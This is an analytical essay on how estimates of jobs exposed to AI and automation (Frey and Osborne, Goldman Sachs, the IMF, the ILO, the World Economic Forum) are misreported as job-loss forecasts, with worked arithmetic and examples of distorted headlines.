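The 47 percent estimate is hard to reconcile with the 2017 test by Arntz and colleagues, in which the US figure fell from 38 to 9 percent once they accounted for differences in tasks within occupations. The safest conclusion is that 9 percent and 47 percent both depend heavily on method, and that the lower figure isn't automatically better.

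### From "at risk" to "lost"

Turning "47 percent at high risk" into "47 percent of jobs will be lost" takes several changes, and different writers made different ones.

Some accounts of the estimate made its time frame sound more definite. The Economist's article quotes Frey and Osborne's phrase "over the next decade or two" but leaves out the "perhaps" before it. Arntz and colleagues, whose paper warns against misreading such estimates, wrote in their introduction that computers could do these jobs "within the next 10 to 20 years". Later in the paper, they quote Frey and Osborne's original sentence, including "unspecified number of years", but with "maybe" instead of "perhaps".

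Others changed what the figure counts. Lordan, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics, cites the study as an example of research into "which occupations will be lost to automation" and reports the result as 47 percent of US occupations. Frey and Osborne's figure is a share of jobs, which can differ widely from a share of occupations because some occupations employ millions of people and others only a few thousand.

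Coelli and Borland state at the start that Frey and Osborne did not intend to predict actual changes in employment. But their own subtitle refers to "predictions of potential job loss", and elsewhere they write "predictions of job loss", without "potential". They describe the cut-off as an assumption by Frey and Osborne that occupations above 0.7 "will be automated". In a footnote, they contrast employment growth since 2013 with "the prediction of disappearing jobs". Someone who read only that footnote would think Frey and Osborne had predicted that jobs would disappear.

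People who reported the lower estimates made the same mistake. IZA's article opens by saying that fewer people are likely to lose their jobs than "previously suspected", which treats both the 47 and the 14 percent as forecasts of job losses. The OECD misreported its own study in the same way. A heading in its *Policy Brief on the Future of Work* (2018) says that "only one in seven jobs may be lost to automation", but the researchers had found that one in seven were highly automatable. A trade publication, Robotics and Automation News, then changed "may" to "will" in its headline, *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs* (2018), though the article itself says only that automation will "affect" these jobs.

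Some articles also used the low figures to reassure readers. The World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), an article about the 9 percent study, answers the question in its headline with "Well, probably not". MIT Technology Review's *Only 14 percent of the world has to worry about robots taking* (2018) applies a result for 32 countries to the whole world.

Job losses could still exceed both the 9 and the 14 percent estimates. If machines take over 30 percent of the work of ten clerks, none of them has a fully automatable job, but their employer may keep only seven. Arntz and colleagues warned readers not to treat their figure as a measure of how many jobs will be lost. They were mainly concerned that it would overstate losses, but it could also understate them.

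### Whether the source was at fault

Coelli and Borland argue that the 47 percent was unreliable before anyone misquoted it. They mainly criticize the 70 labels, on which all the other probabilities depend. Frey and Osborne don't explain how they combined the experts' opinions, so nobody else can repeat the exercise. Some of the labels also look wrong by Frey and Osborne's own rule that an occupation counts as automatable only if all its tasks are. Accountants and auditors got a 1, although O\*NET's list of their tasks includes interviewing workers, supervising audits and advising management on changes to operations. The equipment of 2013 probably couldn't do all of that.

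The wording of the question may have contributed. Frey and Osborne asked the experts to assume that data was available, so the experts did not have to consider the work of collecting it. Of the 13 analytical and professional occupations labelled 1, 12 have average or above-average ratings for "getting information". Coelli and Borland also suspect that technology experts overrate technology, but their examples come from other fields, such as surgeons' views of their own treatments, and they have no direct evidence about the Oxford group.

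Coelli and Borland also found that occupations needing more manual dexterity have higher probabilities of automation on average, although Frey and Osborne expected dexterity to protect jobs. This is less of a problem than it seems, because manual jobs also tend to need less creativity and social skill. When Coelli and Borland fitted a simpler model to the 70 labels and held the other ratings constant, manual dexterity and cramped workspaces did make a label of "automatable" less likely, but finger dexterity still made it more likely.

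The criticism of the labels is persuasive, and it also applies to the 9 and 14 percent estimates. Arntz and colleagues started with probabilities derived from these labels, and Nedelkoska and Quintini built on the same expert assessment. If the experts were too quick to call jobs automatable, both of these estimates are probably too high as well.

Better labels would have changed the size of the figure, but it would still have counted jobs that could be automated, not jobs that would be lost, so bad labels don't explain the distortion. Frey and Osborne are partly to blame because of how they presented the figure. They write in their abstract that "about 47 percent of total US employment is at risk", but they leave out the word "potentially" and don't mention that the time horizon is unspecified or that they had not estimated how many jobs would actually be automated. None of these qualifications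 appears alongside the figure until page 38.

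## Checking whether exposed jobs were reported as lost jobs

Many of the headline numbers published since ChatGPT's release are exposure estimates, but people often repeat them as counts of jobs that will disappear. Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs have published both exposure estimates and forecasts of job losses, so their work is useful for checking whether the two have been confused. They estimate that AI could automate a quarter of US work, but their main forecasts of displacement range from 6 to 9 percent of workers.

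### How Goldman arrived at 300 million

In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) wrote that generative AI could expose "the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs to automation". They reached that figure in five steps.

1. They took the 39 broad work activities in O\*NET and judged that AI could automate 13 of them, including processing information, scheduling and administrative work.
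2. They assumed that AI could do these activities up to level 4 on O\*NET's seven-point scale of difficulty. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is level 4, and analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is level 6.
3. For each of more than 900 occupations, they estimated the share of the workload that AI could take over, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. They ruled out occupations in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labour.
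4. They weighted each occupation by its number of workers. This gave 25 percent for the United States as a whole, with 46 percent in office and administrative support and 6 percent in construction.
5. They extended the result to other countries, adjusting for each country's mix of industries and assuming that AI would not affect farming in emerging economies. The share for the world came to 18 percent.

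The 300 million is this 18 percent expressed as full-time jobs. The economists didn't print the total they multiplied by, but it follows from the other two numbers:

300 million ÷ 0.18 = about 1.67 billion full-time jobs

That is surprisingly low, given that McKinsey projected a 2030 workforce of 2.66 billion in just 46 countries. Goldman's economists may have covered fewer countries or left out some kinds of work, but readers cannot tell from the report.

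The figure is in full-time equivalents because it includes only the share of each job's work that AI could do. For example, if 100 office workers and 100 construction workers all match the average for their group, AI could do 46 percent of each office worker's work and 6 percent of each construction worker's. This adds up to 52 full-time equivalents, but all 200 people would still have more than half of their work left.

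Hatzius and colleagues made a separate, much smaller estimate of how many jobs AI might replace. "For illustration", they assumed that AI would probably replace a job if it could do at least half of the work, and would assist the worker if it could do 10 to 49 percent. Under these assumptions, AI would replace 7 percent of US jobs, assist workers in 63 percent and not affect the other 30 percent. The 7 percent depends heavily on the cut-off, as Frey and Osborne's 47 percent did. In most of the exposed occupations, AI could do between 25 and 50 percent of the work, so a slightly lower cut-off might have produced a much larger number.

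The economists gave no date for the 300 million figure. They wrote "if generative AI delivers on its promised capabilities", and said they were too uncertain about the findings to include them in the bank's main economic forecasts.

AI has since moved well past level 4, but by Goldman's own method, much more powerful AI raises the US share only from 25 to 27 percent. Combining AI with robots raises it to 35 percent.

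### Goldman's forecasts of displacement

The bank's later forecasts count people who lose their present jobs.

| Published | US workers displaced | Rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 7 percent, as an illustration | None given |
| August 2025 | 6 to 7 percent | 0.5 percentage points |
| March 2026 | 6 to 7 percent over about ten years | 0.6 percentage points |
| June 2026 | About 9 percent, or 15 million, over ten years | Less than 1 percentage point |

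The economists reached the similar percentages in the first two rows in different ways, so neither figure confirms the other. For Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong examined more than 800 occupations and considered how repetitive the tasks are, how damaging an AI error would be, how closely tasks depend on each other, and how the value of the exposed tasks compares with wages. Their baseline was 6 to 7 percent, with a range of 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions. If employers everywhere adopted only the current uses of AI and cut jobs in proportion to the efficiency gained, 2.5 percent of US employment would be at risk.

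Briggs and Dong expected the effect on unemployment to be small and brief. In the past, each percentage point of productivity growth from new technology had raised the unemployment rate by 0.3 points, and the increase had usually disappeared after two years. Goldman's assumed 15 percent productivity gain, spread over ten years, is roughly 1.5 points a year:

1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 percentage points

This matches the half-point rise they forecast. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026) put the rise at 0.6 points, and Briggs warned that the effects would be "much larger" if employers made most of the cuts early.

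In June 2026 the bank raised its displacement estimate to about 9 percent. The payments news site PYMNTS, relaying a report by Seeking Alpha, said the economists had switched from measuring the "stock" of unemployed workers to measuring the "flow" of workers out of their jobs. The flow includes people who quickly find other work, so the new method could produce a higher figure even if nothing about AI had changed.

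The new method assumes that each 1 percent gain in productivity from technology raises the rate of job destruction by 0.5 to 0.6 percent over the next two years. If those are percentage points of all jobs, the upper value reproduces the headline number:

15 × 0.6 = 9 percent of workers

The lower value gives 7.5 percent, or about 12.5 million people.

Displacing 15 million workers could also raise unemployment only slightly. If 1.5 million were displaced each year and all of them took a full year to find work, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.9 percentage points, based on the workforce of 167 million implied by Goldman's figures. Briggs expects most people to find work sooner.

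Goldman's economists have consistently said that new jobs will make up for lost ones in the long run. In 2023 they cited research showing that 60 percent of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. They also reported that technology created new work about as fast as it displaced workers until around 1980, but has displaced them faster since then. They concluded that AI's direct effect on labour demand could be negative in the near term.

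### How "exposed" became "lost" and "eliminated"

Nine days after the 2023 report, the writer Alex Banks (2023) opened a Twitter thread by saying that Goldman's economists "predict 300 million jobs will be lost to automation". Further down, Banks correctly reported that AI could substitute for a quarter of current work. Readers could tell from this that the opening claim was wrong, but only if they knew that substituting for a share of work doesn't mean eliminating the same share of jobs.

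The financial site 24/7 Wall St. made the same change in a headline. Austin Smith's *Goldman Sachs Is Saying 300m Jobs Will Be Lost to AI* attributes a definite prediction to the bank. In the transcript below the headline, Doug McIntyre, one of two commentators, says only that AI "could destroy" 300 million jobs. He then makes fun of banks and consultancies that act as if they know what will happen in ten years.

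PYMNTS's headline *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* changes the displacement forecast in a different way. It turns "could" into "will" and leaves out the ten-year period. It also replaces "displaced" with "eliminate", which suggests that the economy will end up with 15 million fewer jobs. The article itself says that the jobs "could be displaced" and reports Briggs's expectation that AI will create new ones.

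*Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* (2026), an article by TheStreet that ran in the Miami Herald, was more careful. It kept "could" and the ten-year period, and ended by describing 15 million workers "finding themselves in different jobs", which is close to what Briggs forecast. Harvey's *Goldman Sachs* (2025), an article for the technology site eWeek, also reported the August 2025 forecast well, including the 2.5 percent figure and the expectation that the disruption would be temporary.

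Others made the forecasts sound more reassuring than they were. *Goldman Stories of Workforce Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, places displacement of 6 to 7 percent "at the outer edge of possibility". That was Goldman's baseline, and its range went up to 14 percent, so a reader of the article would mistake the expected result for the worst case.

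Goldman's wording has made the exposure figure easier to misread. In the 2023 charts, the economists labelled their shares of work as shares of "employment". The March 2026 article stated that "300 million jobs globally are exposed to automation by AI", without the words "equivalent" or "full-time". This came directly after a sentence about AI's impact over ten years, so readers could assume that the 300 million figure also covers ten years. But nobody at Goldman wrote that the jobs would be lost. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) puts the effect so far at a far smaller number, roughly 16,000 fewer new jobs a month.

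### What the IMF and the ILO count

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and 60 percent in advanced economies, are exposed to AI. It expects some workers in these jobs to benefit because AI will make them more productive. Reporting the 40 percent as job losses therefore wrongly includes workers the IMF expects to benefit.

The ILO's figures are lower. Its researchers worked with Poland's National Research Institute to score nearly 30,000 tasks and had experts check the results. The ILO's May 2025 press release, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, reports that 25 percent of jobs worldwide, and 34 percent in high-income countries, are in occupations potentially exposed to generative AI. The researchers sorted these occupations by level of exposure. Párraga Pérez (2025) reports that 3.3 percent of workers are in the highest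 level, in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, a summary on a European Union website. About seven in eight exposed workers are therefore outside the group whose jobs AI could come closest to automating.

Neither the ILO's 25 percent nor the IMF's 40 percent is a forecast of job losses, so the difference between them doesn't mean that the ILO expects fewer losses than the IMF.

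The ILO's press release says that its figures show "potential exposure, not actual job losses", but its title includes the phrase "at risk". The title at least names the outcome, the transformation of jobs. The Guardian Nigeria's headline, *25% of global employment at risk of exposure to GenAI*, omits this outcome and makes exposure itself sound like the harm. In the ILO's index, exposure is a property that a job already has, so no job can be "at risk" of it. The article later says that transformation is more likely than replacement.

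HSE Review's *ILO warns GenAI may affect women's jobs more* (2026) reports a March 2026 ILO estimate that about 29 percent of mainly female occupations are exposed. The 25 percent figure from 2025 is a share of jobs, not occupations, so comparing the two cannot show whether exposure has risen.

### Corrections by the researchers

In February 2026, the ILO published the clearest correction of how people read these studies. Its researchers wrote in a brief on exposure measures that the scores "cannot be interpreted as predictions of job displacement, productivity gains or reskilling needs". The news service Digital Watch reported this accurately in its headline, *ILO warns against treating AI exposure indicators as job-loss forecasts*.

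However, the brief isn't entirely consistent. Its introduction says exposure measures "help forecast automation risks" and priorities for investment in retraining. A government official could quote the brief either for or against using the scores to plan training.

MIT's Project Iceberg was more specific about its own figure, explaining that the 12 percent refers to wage value, not jobs. An editor can use this to correct a sentence that reports the figure as a share of jobs.

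Lund and colleagues traced how researchers and policy organisations have reused the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* since 2023. In that paper, Eloundou and colleagues warned that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if occupations cannot really be broken down into tasks. Lund and colleagues found that people who reuse the scores do not always mention such limitations.

Researchers can also overstate their own results when they write for the public. Michelle Yin of Northwestern University and two co-authors did the rerun of the 2023 scoring in which average exposures differed by a factor of up to 3.6. In an opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin wrote that higher exposure predicted employment losses with one model's scores and gains with another's. In the abstract of the study, *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational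 Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico describe the second result as "an insignificant positive", meaning that it could easily be due to chance. The models do disagree, but the study doesn't show that exposure led to job gains.

### What exposure scores leave out

An exposure score doesn't show whether automating a task would be profitable for an employer. The ILO brief points out that the measures ignore wages, so a task that costs little to do by hand can score as high as an expensive one. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, add that the scores leave out legal liability, regulatory compliance and physical safety. An AI system might draft a safety certificate in seconds, but a firm may still want an engineer to sign it and take responsibility.

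The scores also treat tasks as separate. Suppose a job has five steps and AI can do three of them. If these are the first three, a worker can hand them all to AI and take over at step four. If they are the first, third and fifth, the worker and AI have to pass the work back and forth, and checking it each time may use up the time saved. Both jobs get an exposure score of 60 percent. Using a 2026 model that Lund and colleagues discuss, Demirer and colleagues found that the order of tasks helps determine which jobs firms can automate.

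The scores also cannot show whether AI takes over the most or the least skilled part of a job. Lund and colleagues cite a study of job postings in 39 countries, which found that automation predicted stagnating wages and job losses only when it lowered the expertise required.

Exposure scores also depend on which AI model does the scoring. In the rerun by Yin, Vu and Persico, agreement between the three AI models fell as low as 57 percent. In the opinion piece, which also included GPT-4, the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent across models. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives the example of accountants, whom Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated highly exposed and Google's Gemini 2.5 rated much lower.

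Even a single model may give inconsistent labels. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi changed only the "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, and more than 20 percent of the labels changed. When they gave the models news articles and research abstracts to base their answers on, fewer than 1.6 percent of the labels changed. These sources make the labels more repeatable but not necessarily correct, because news coverage of AI can be too optimistic.

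Some of the uncertainty would remain even if every rater agreed, because researchers must still choose a weight for tasks that need extra software, which Eloundou and colleagues set at one half. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write the score of an occupation in a way that makes this choice visible. In simplified form:

score = D + δ × S

Here D is the share of working time spent on tasks that AI can speed up directly, S is the share spent on tasks that would need further software or integration, and δ (delta) is the weight given to S, from 0 to 1. An invented occupation with D = 0.30 and S = 0.50 scores 0.30 if δ is 0, 0.55 if δ is 0.5, and 0.80 if δ is 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, its workers count as exposed if δ is 0.5 or 1, but not if δ is 0.

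The researchers applied this to the original 2023 ratings and counted the US workers in occupations that scored above 0.5:

| Credit for tasks that need more software (δ) | US workers counted as exposed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million |

The highest count is more than thirteen times the lowest, although the ratings, jobs and technology are the same. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine how much credit is right, because that depends on how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today.

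### What exposure scores are good for

The scores are more reliable for ranking occupations than for counting exposed workers. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compares ratings of 894 occupations by three AI models. The models gave the occupations different levels of exposure but ranked them in almost the same order, with correlations of about 0.97 for the two pairs of models reported, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

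Part of this agreement is easy to achieve, since any sensible rater will score a desk job higher than roofing. The correlation between the same paper's measure and the 2023 scores was about 0.92, but it fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 when the comparison included only tasks that had not been ruled out for requiring physical work. The scores therefore separate office work from manual work much better than they separate different kinds of office work.

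An occupation's score can also change substantially with the method. Using newer models and more evidence, Mouchel and colleagues lowered the score for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21 and raised the score for paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. Across all occupations, the old and new rankings still had a correlation of 0.91. A training agency could reasonably use such a ranking to decide which broad groups of occupations to study first, but it isn't a good basis for a court reporter's decision to change careers.

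Rankings from different periods agree less. The ILO brief compares several measures with wages and finds that Frey and Osborne's probabilities tend to be higher for low-paid occupations (a correlation of −0.56), while the scores of Eloundou and colleagues tend to be higher for well-paid ones (0.42). A ranking's accuracy depends on its assumptions about what AI can do. Experts in 2013 expected that creative and analytical work could not be automated, and generative AI proved them wrong.

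There is some evidence that the newer rankings reflect how people use AI. Mouchel and colleagues compared the 2023 scores with records of Claude use and found a rank correlation of 0.70 across 756 occupations. The test is not fully independent, because Anthropic, which makes Claude, used the 2023 scores to filter its usage data. Claude users may also differ from workers in general.

Exposure scores are useful mainly because they are available early. Employment data can show an effect only after employers have acted, and even then the cause is hard to isolate. In August 2025, Goldman's economists found no significant correlation between AI exposure and job growth, unemployment or layoffs across the economy. More than a year later, *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) found a stronger link between exposure and weak employment growth in 2022–2025 than during the pandemic, but cautioned that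 its design could not establish AI as the cause. A government that waited for clear employment data would have had nothing to guide it from 2022 to 2025.

Exposure scores can help researchers decide which occupations to study. Humlum and Vestergaard, for example, used the 2023 scores to choose occupations for a study of chatbot use in Denmark. This use is sound because a poor score would lead them to study the wrong occupation but wouldn't determine what they found there.

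A ranking of occupations by exposure doesn't show who most needs help. Manning and colleagues, cited by Lund and colleagues, combined exposure with workers' savings, transferable skills, age and ability to move for work. They found that highly exposed workers tend to be better placed to adapt than others. The people who might need the most support are the smaller groups with high exposure and few resources.

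### A test for "exposed", "affected" and "at risk"

A reader can test a sentence that uses one of these words by restating it as "these jobs include tasks that AI could do or speed up." If the writer's conclusion no longer follows, the source needs to contain a separate estimate of what employers would do. Without one, the writer has treated exposure as job loss. When a writer calls jobs "at risk", the reader also needs to know what the risk is.

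| Statement | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| "300 million jobs globally are exposed to automation by AI" (Goldman Sachs, March 2026) | Passes if "jobs" means the equivalent of full-time jobs. It gives no support for a claim about losses. |
| "One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI" (ILO, 2025) | Passes if "transformed" means that tasks may change. The source doesn't say that the jobs will go. |
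| "25% of global employment at risk of exposure to GenAI" (The Guardian Nigeria) | Fails, because exposure is what the ILO measured and not something that might happen to the jobs. |
| "GenAI may affect women's jobs more" (HSE Review, 2026) | Passes, but "affect" could mean help or harm. |
| 2.5 percent of US employment "at risk of related job loss" (Goldman Sachs, August 2025) | Passes, because the economists stated an assumption about employers, which is that they cut jobs in proportion to efficiency gains. |

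## Checking whether jobs displaced were reported without jobs created

The World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs reports are a good test of whether writers report displaced and created jobs together, because all five editions estimate both. In January 2025, the Forum estimated that 92 million jobs would be displaced and 170 million created by 2030. Some news stories presented these estimates as a warning about AI layoffs, and others as evidence that AI would create 78 million jobs.

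### How the Forum turns a survey into millions of jobs

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) uses a mid-2024 survey of executives at 1,043 companies, which employ 14.1 million people and operate in 55 economies. The Forum estimated job numbers from the survey answers in four steps.

1. Each company named up to five roles in each of four groups: main roles it expected to grow, main roles it expected to shrink, main roles it expected to stay stable, and small but strategically important roles it expected to grow.
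2. It estimated what share of its workforce each group made up, and how much the growing and shrinking groups would change by 2030.
3. The Forum averaged the answers for each role, counting "stable" as zero.
4. It multiplied each average by the ILO's estimate of how many employees work in that occupation. The ILO's data by occupation doesn't include China, so the Forum scaled the numbers up, assuming that China has the same mix of jobs as the rest of the world.

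In an invented example, 100 companies of equal weight name cashiers as one of their roles. Ten expect 10 percent growth, 30 expect no change and 60 expect a 20 percent decline:

(10 × 10 + 30 × 0 − 60 × 20) ÷ 100 = −11 percent

If 50 million people work as cashiers, the Forum would estimate a loss of 5.5 million jobs.

The survey targeted companies with at least 500 employees and left out small enterprises and the informal sector. The Forum had too few answers about many roles to estimate their growth. The roles it could estimate cover 1.18 billion of the world's 2.76 billion employees. The surveyed companies have 14.1 million jobs, so each one stands for about 84 jobs in the final estimate.

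The World Economic Forum warns in its chapter on the jobs outlook that conclusions from this subset "should not be treated as comprehensive". But it also describes the 170 million new jobs as 14 percent of "today's total employment". They are 14 percent of the 1.18 billion in the subset, and only about 6 percent of all employees.

The Forum expects 35 million more farmworker jobs by 2030, mostly because of efforts to cut emissions and adapt to climate change. That equals nearly half of the 78 million net gain. The survey's coverage matters here because the forecast rests on the expectations of large companies, while many farmworkers work on small farms or without a formal contract.

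### The five editions

| Edition | Displaced | Created | Net change | Horizon | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7.1 million | 2 million | −5.1 million | 2020 | 15 economies, counting two regional blocs as one each |
| 2018 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million | 2022 | Large employers outside farming in 20 economies |
| 2020 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million | 2025 | 15 industries in 26 economies |
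| 2023 | 83 million | 69 million | −14 million | 2027 | Roles with 673 million jobs, from a survey in 45 economies |
| 2025 | 92 million | 170 million | +78 million | 2030 | Roles with 1.18 billion employees, from a survey in 55 economies |

The World Economic Forum forecast a net loss of jobs in the 2016 and 2023 editions of *Future of Jobs*, so a "net loss" headline about either edition would be faithful. Its 2016 press release, *Five Million Jobs by 2020*, announced "a net loss of over 5 million jobs". Blaming AI for that loss would still have been a distortion. In the full 2016 report, only 7 percent of respondents rated AI among the top trends affecting their industry, and respondents considered geopolitical volatility by far the biggest threat to employment.

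The table can't be read as a trend, because the Forum changed its coverage and its method. The 2016 figures are so small partly because the Forum added up net changes for broad families of jobs. Its chart of these changes shows six families growing by a total of 2.02 million jobs and six shrinking by 7.17 million, which match the published totals. An office job lost at one company and an office job created at another therefore cancelled out before the Forum counted anything as lost or gained.

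The 2016 totals also seem to leave out China. The Forum says its 15 economies have 1.86 billion workers, 770 million of them in China, but it also says it had no comparable data on Chinese occupations. Its chart of the workforce by job family adds up to about 1.08 billion, which is roughly the number of workers outside China.

The scaling from survey answers to published totals was simpler in 2018. According to the World Economic Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), the surveyed companies expected to lose 984,000 jobs and gain 1.74 million. The published totals, 75 million jobs lost and 133 million gained, are both about 76 times larger.

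The 2020 edition is harder to follow. In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020), employers expected declining roles to shrink from 15.4 to 9 percent of their workforce, and emerging roles to grow from 7.8 to 13.5 percent. That is a fall of 6.4 percentage points and a rise of only 5.7, yet the Forum estimated that more jobs would be created than displaced. If the 6.4 points correspond to 85 million jobs, then 5.7 points of the same workforce come to about 76 million:

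85 million × 5.7 ÷ 6.4 = 76 million

This would be a net loss of 9 million rather than a net gain of 12 million. The World Economic Forum must have scaled jobs displaced and jobs created differently, perhaps by giving some industries more weight, so whether the 2020 result is a gain or a loss depends on the scaling. In the appendix to the full report, the Forum advises caution in generalising the results to a whole industry or country.

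### When created and displaced jobs are added together

The Forum also publishes a figure for "churn", which is jobs created plus jobs displaced, as a share of current jobs. For 2025 it is 22 percent:

(170 million + 92 million) ÷ 1.18 billion = 22 percent

Writers often treat churn as the share of existing jobs that will be affected. WORKTECH Academy, which studies the future of work, gave both totals and named the main causes correctly, but then wrote that structural changes would affect 22 percent of today's jobs. Most of that 22 percent is jobs that don't exist yet. The Forum expects 8 percent of today's jobs to be displaced.

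Fortune (2023) did the same with the previous edition, reporting that nearly a quarter of all jobs would change within five years. The 2023 figures for created and displaced jobs add up to 152 million, or 23 percent of the 673 million jobs in the dataset. Existing jobs that the Forum expected to disappear made up only 12 percent of the dataset. Because churn adds created and displaced jobs together, a reader also couldn't tell from "a quarter of jobs will change" that the 2023 edition forecast a net loss and the 2025 edition a net gain.

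### One press release, two opposite headlines

In October 2020, two trade publications covered the new edition using the same press release, which Scoop (2020), a New Zealand news site, also carried. The two articles open almost word for word the same, but the headline in The Recycler, *COVID and automation to claim 85 million jobs* (2020), gives only the jobs displaced, while the one in People Matters, *Robot revolution will create 97 Mn new jobs*, gives only the jobs created. Neither headline gives the net gain of 12 million, so someone who saw only one would expect either large job losses or large job gains.

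The Recycler also changed the stated cause of the job losses. The Forum attributed the 85 million job losses to "a shift in the division of labour between humans and machines". It discussed the pandemic as a second source of disruption, but didn't count pandemic job losses in that figure.

### How the 2025 edition became a story about layoffs

CNN's story, which the Utah news site KSL republished as *41% of companies worldwide plan to reduce workforces by 2030*, opens with the words "Artificial intelligence is coming for your job". It reports that 41 percent of employers intend to downsize as AI automates certain tasks, which is close to the wording of the World Economic Forum's press release, *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025). It also reports that 77 percent of employers planned to retrain staff to work with AI. But the story omits the Forum's figures for jobs created (170 million), jobs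 displaced (92 million) and the net gain (78 million).

The 41 percent is a share of employers, so it doesn't measure how many jobs they will cut. A company that plans to cut 20 of its 10,000 jobs counts the same as one that plans to cut half. Employers could choose more than one strategy. In its chapter on workforce strategies, the World Economic Forum reports that 69 percent planned to recruit people who can design or improve AI tools, 62 percent planned to hire people who can work with AI, and 47 percent planned to move staff out of roles that AI disrupts. So many of the companies planning cuts must also be planning to hire.

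The number takes some care to trace because the same chapter also gives 41 percent as the share of employers who expect to cut staff whose skills become obsolete. The World Economic Forum rounds both figures to 40 percent in its summary of key findings.

The 41 percent was also not unusually high. In 2018, nearly half of the companies surveyed expected automation to shrink their full-time workforce by 2022. The World Economic Forum reported in its 2020 key findings that 43 percent planned cuts because of new technology, while 34 percent planned to expand for the same reason. The survey questions differed, so these figures don't establish a decline, but they don't indicate a sudden rise in 2025 either.

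CNN's story also compared the two latest editions misleadingly. The Forum's forecast had improved from a net loss of 14 million jobs in the 2023 report to a net gain of 78 million in the 2025 report, and its 2025 figures for AI also show a small net gain. But a reader would conclude that the outlook had worsened, because CNN pointed out that the 2025 report, unlike the 2023 one, did not describe most technologies, including AI, as "a net positive" for jobs.

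Other outlets then made the story stronger:

- Salon (2025), crediting CNN, contrasted the report with "previous years", although CNN had compared it only with 2023.
- The Ukrainian site 112.ua, in 112.ua's *Half of companies worldwide want to replace some workers with artificial intelligence*, rounded 41 percent up to half. It also wrote that the study "does not foresee" a positive impact of technology, where CNN had written only that the report did not say so.
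- Royle (2025), in *Nearly half of bosses worldwide have plans to fire and replace you*, an article for Fortune, turned a planned reduction into firing, although employers can also leave vacancies unfilled.
- My First Paycheck's *AI Revolution Set to Eliminate 41% of Jobs by 2030* turned the share of employers into a share of jobs. The text below the headline has the correct unit, but the headline is about five times the Forum's estimate of 8 percent, which covers displacement from all causes.

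GZERO Media (2025) also led with the 41 percent, but it then gave both totals, 170 million jobs created and 92 million displaced, and attributed the new jobs to "macro trends including the rise of AI". A story can open with the employers' plans without distorting the forecast, as long as it goes on to give the totals and their causes.

### How AI got the credit for 78 million jobs

The technology site Ars Technica responded to CNN's story with an article headlined "AI could create 78 million more jobs than it eliminates by 2030". The article also appears in The Herald, a Zimbabwean newspaper, and on the blog Kowatek under nearly the same headline. It criticises CNN's headline for missing the broader picture, and it gives jobs created, jobs displaced and the net change. But it introduces a different distortion by attributing all three figures to AI.

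TechRadar's *AI might end up creating more jobs than it ends* makes the same mistake, stating that AI "will displace 92 million workers" and "will create 78 million new jobs". It also gives the net gain of 78 million as the number of new jobs, which should be 170 million.

A year later, eWeek's *170 Million New Jobs, 92 Million Lost* gave a darker account, saying that the Forum's report recognises AI as a "violent disruptor" of the job market and linking this to the 92 million displaced roles. The article also reports the 170 million new roles, so the problem is again the cause it gives for the losses, not an omission of the jobs created.

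The Forum's totals cover all the major trends that employers expect to affect their workforce. These are the figures it gives for individual causes, in millions of jobs:

| Cause | Created | Displaced | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider digital access | 19 | 9 | +10 |
| Growing working-age populations | not given | not given | +9 |
| Adapting to climate change | not given | not given | +5 |
| Trade restrictions, subsidies and geopolitical conflict | not given | not given | +5 |
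| Ageing and shrinking working-age populations | 11 | 7 | +4 |
| Reducing climate change | not given | not given | +3 |
| AI and information processing | 11 | 9 | +2 |
| Rising cost of living | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Energy generation, storage and distribution | not given | not given | +1 |
| Slower economic growth | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Robots and autonomous systems | not given | not given | −5 |
| **All causes** | **170** | **92** | **+78** |

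AI and information processing together account for about 6 percent of the jobs created, 10 percent of those displaced and less than 3 percent of the net gain. Growth in the working-age population contributes more than four times as much to the net gain. If robots are counted as AI, AI's effect becomes a net loss of 3 million jobs.

Even these figures are rough, because they depend on employers' opinions about why a role will grow or shrink, and a company may have several reasons for hiring the same person. The net figures for the causes in the table add up to only 34 million, leaving more than half of the 78 million unexplained. The Forum's breakdown doesn't show exactly where the rest comes from, and it would be wrong to assign it to AI.

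Some of the confusion began with the Forum. The headline of its 2025 press release includes "78 Million New Job Opportunities", which makes a net figure sound like a count of new jobs. The Forum also uses "displace" in two senses. In its key findings, it expects slower growth to displace 1.6 million jobs. This is probably a net figure, because in the chapter on jobs it expects slower growth to destroy 3 million jobs and create 2 million. In the press release, it expects price pressures and slower growth to displace 6 million jobs, which matches the gross losses of 3 million from each.

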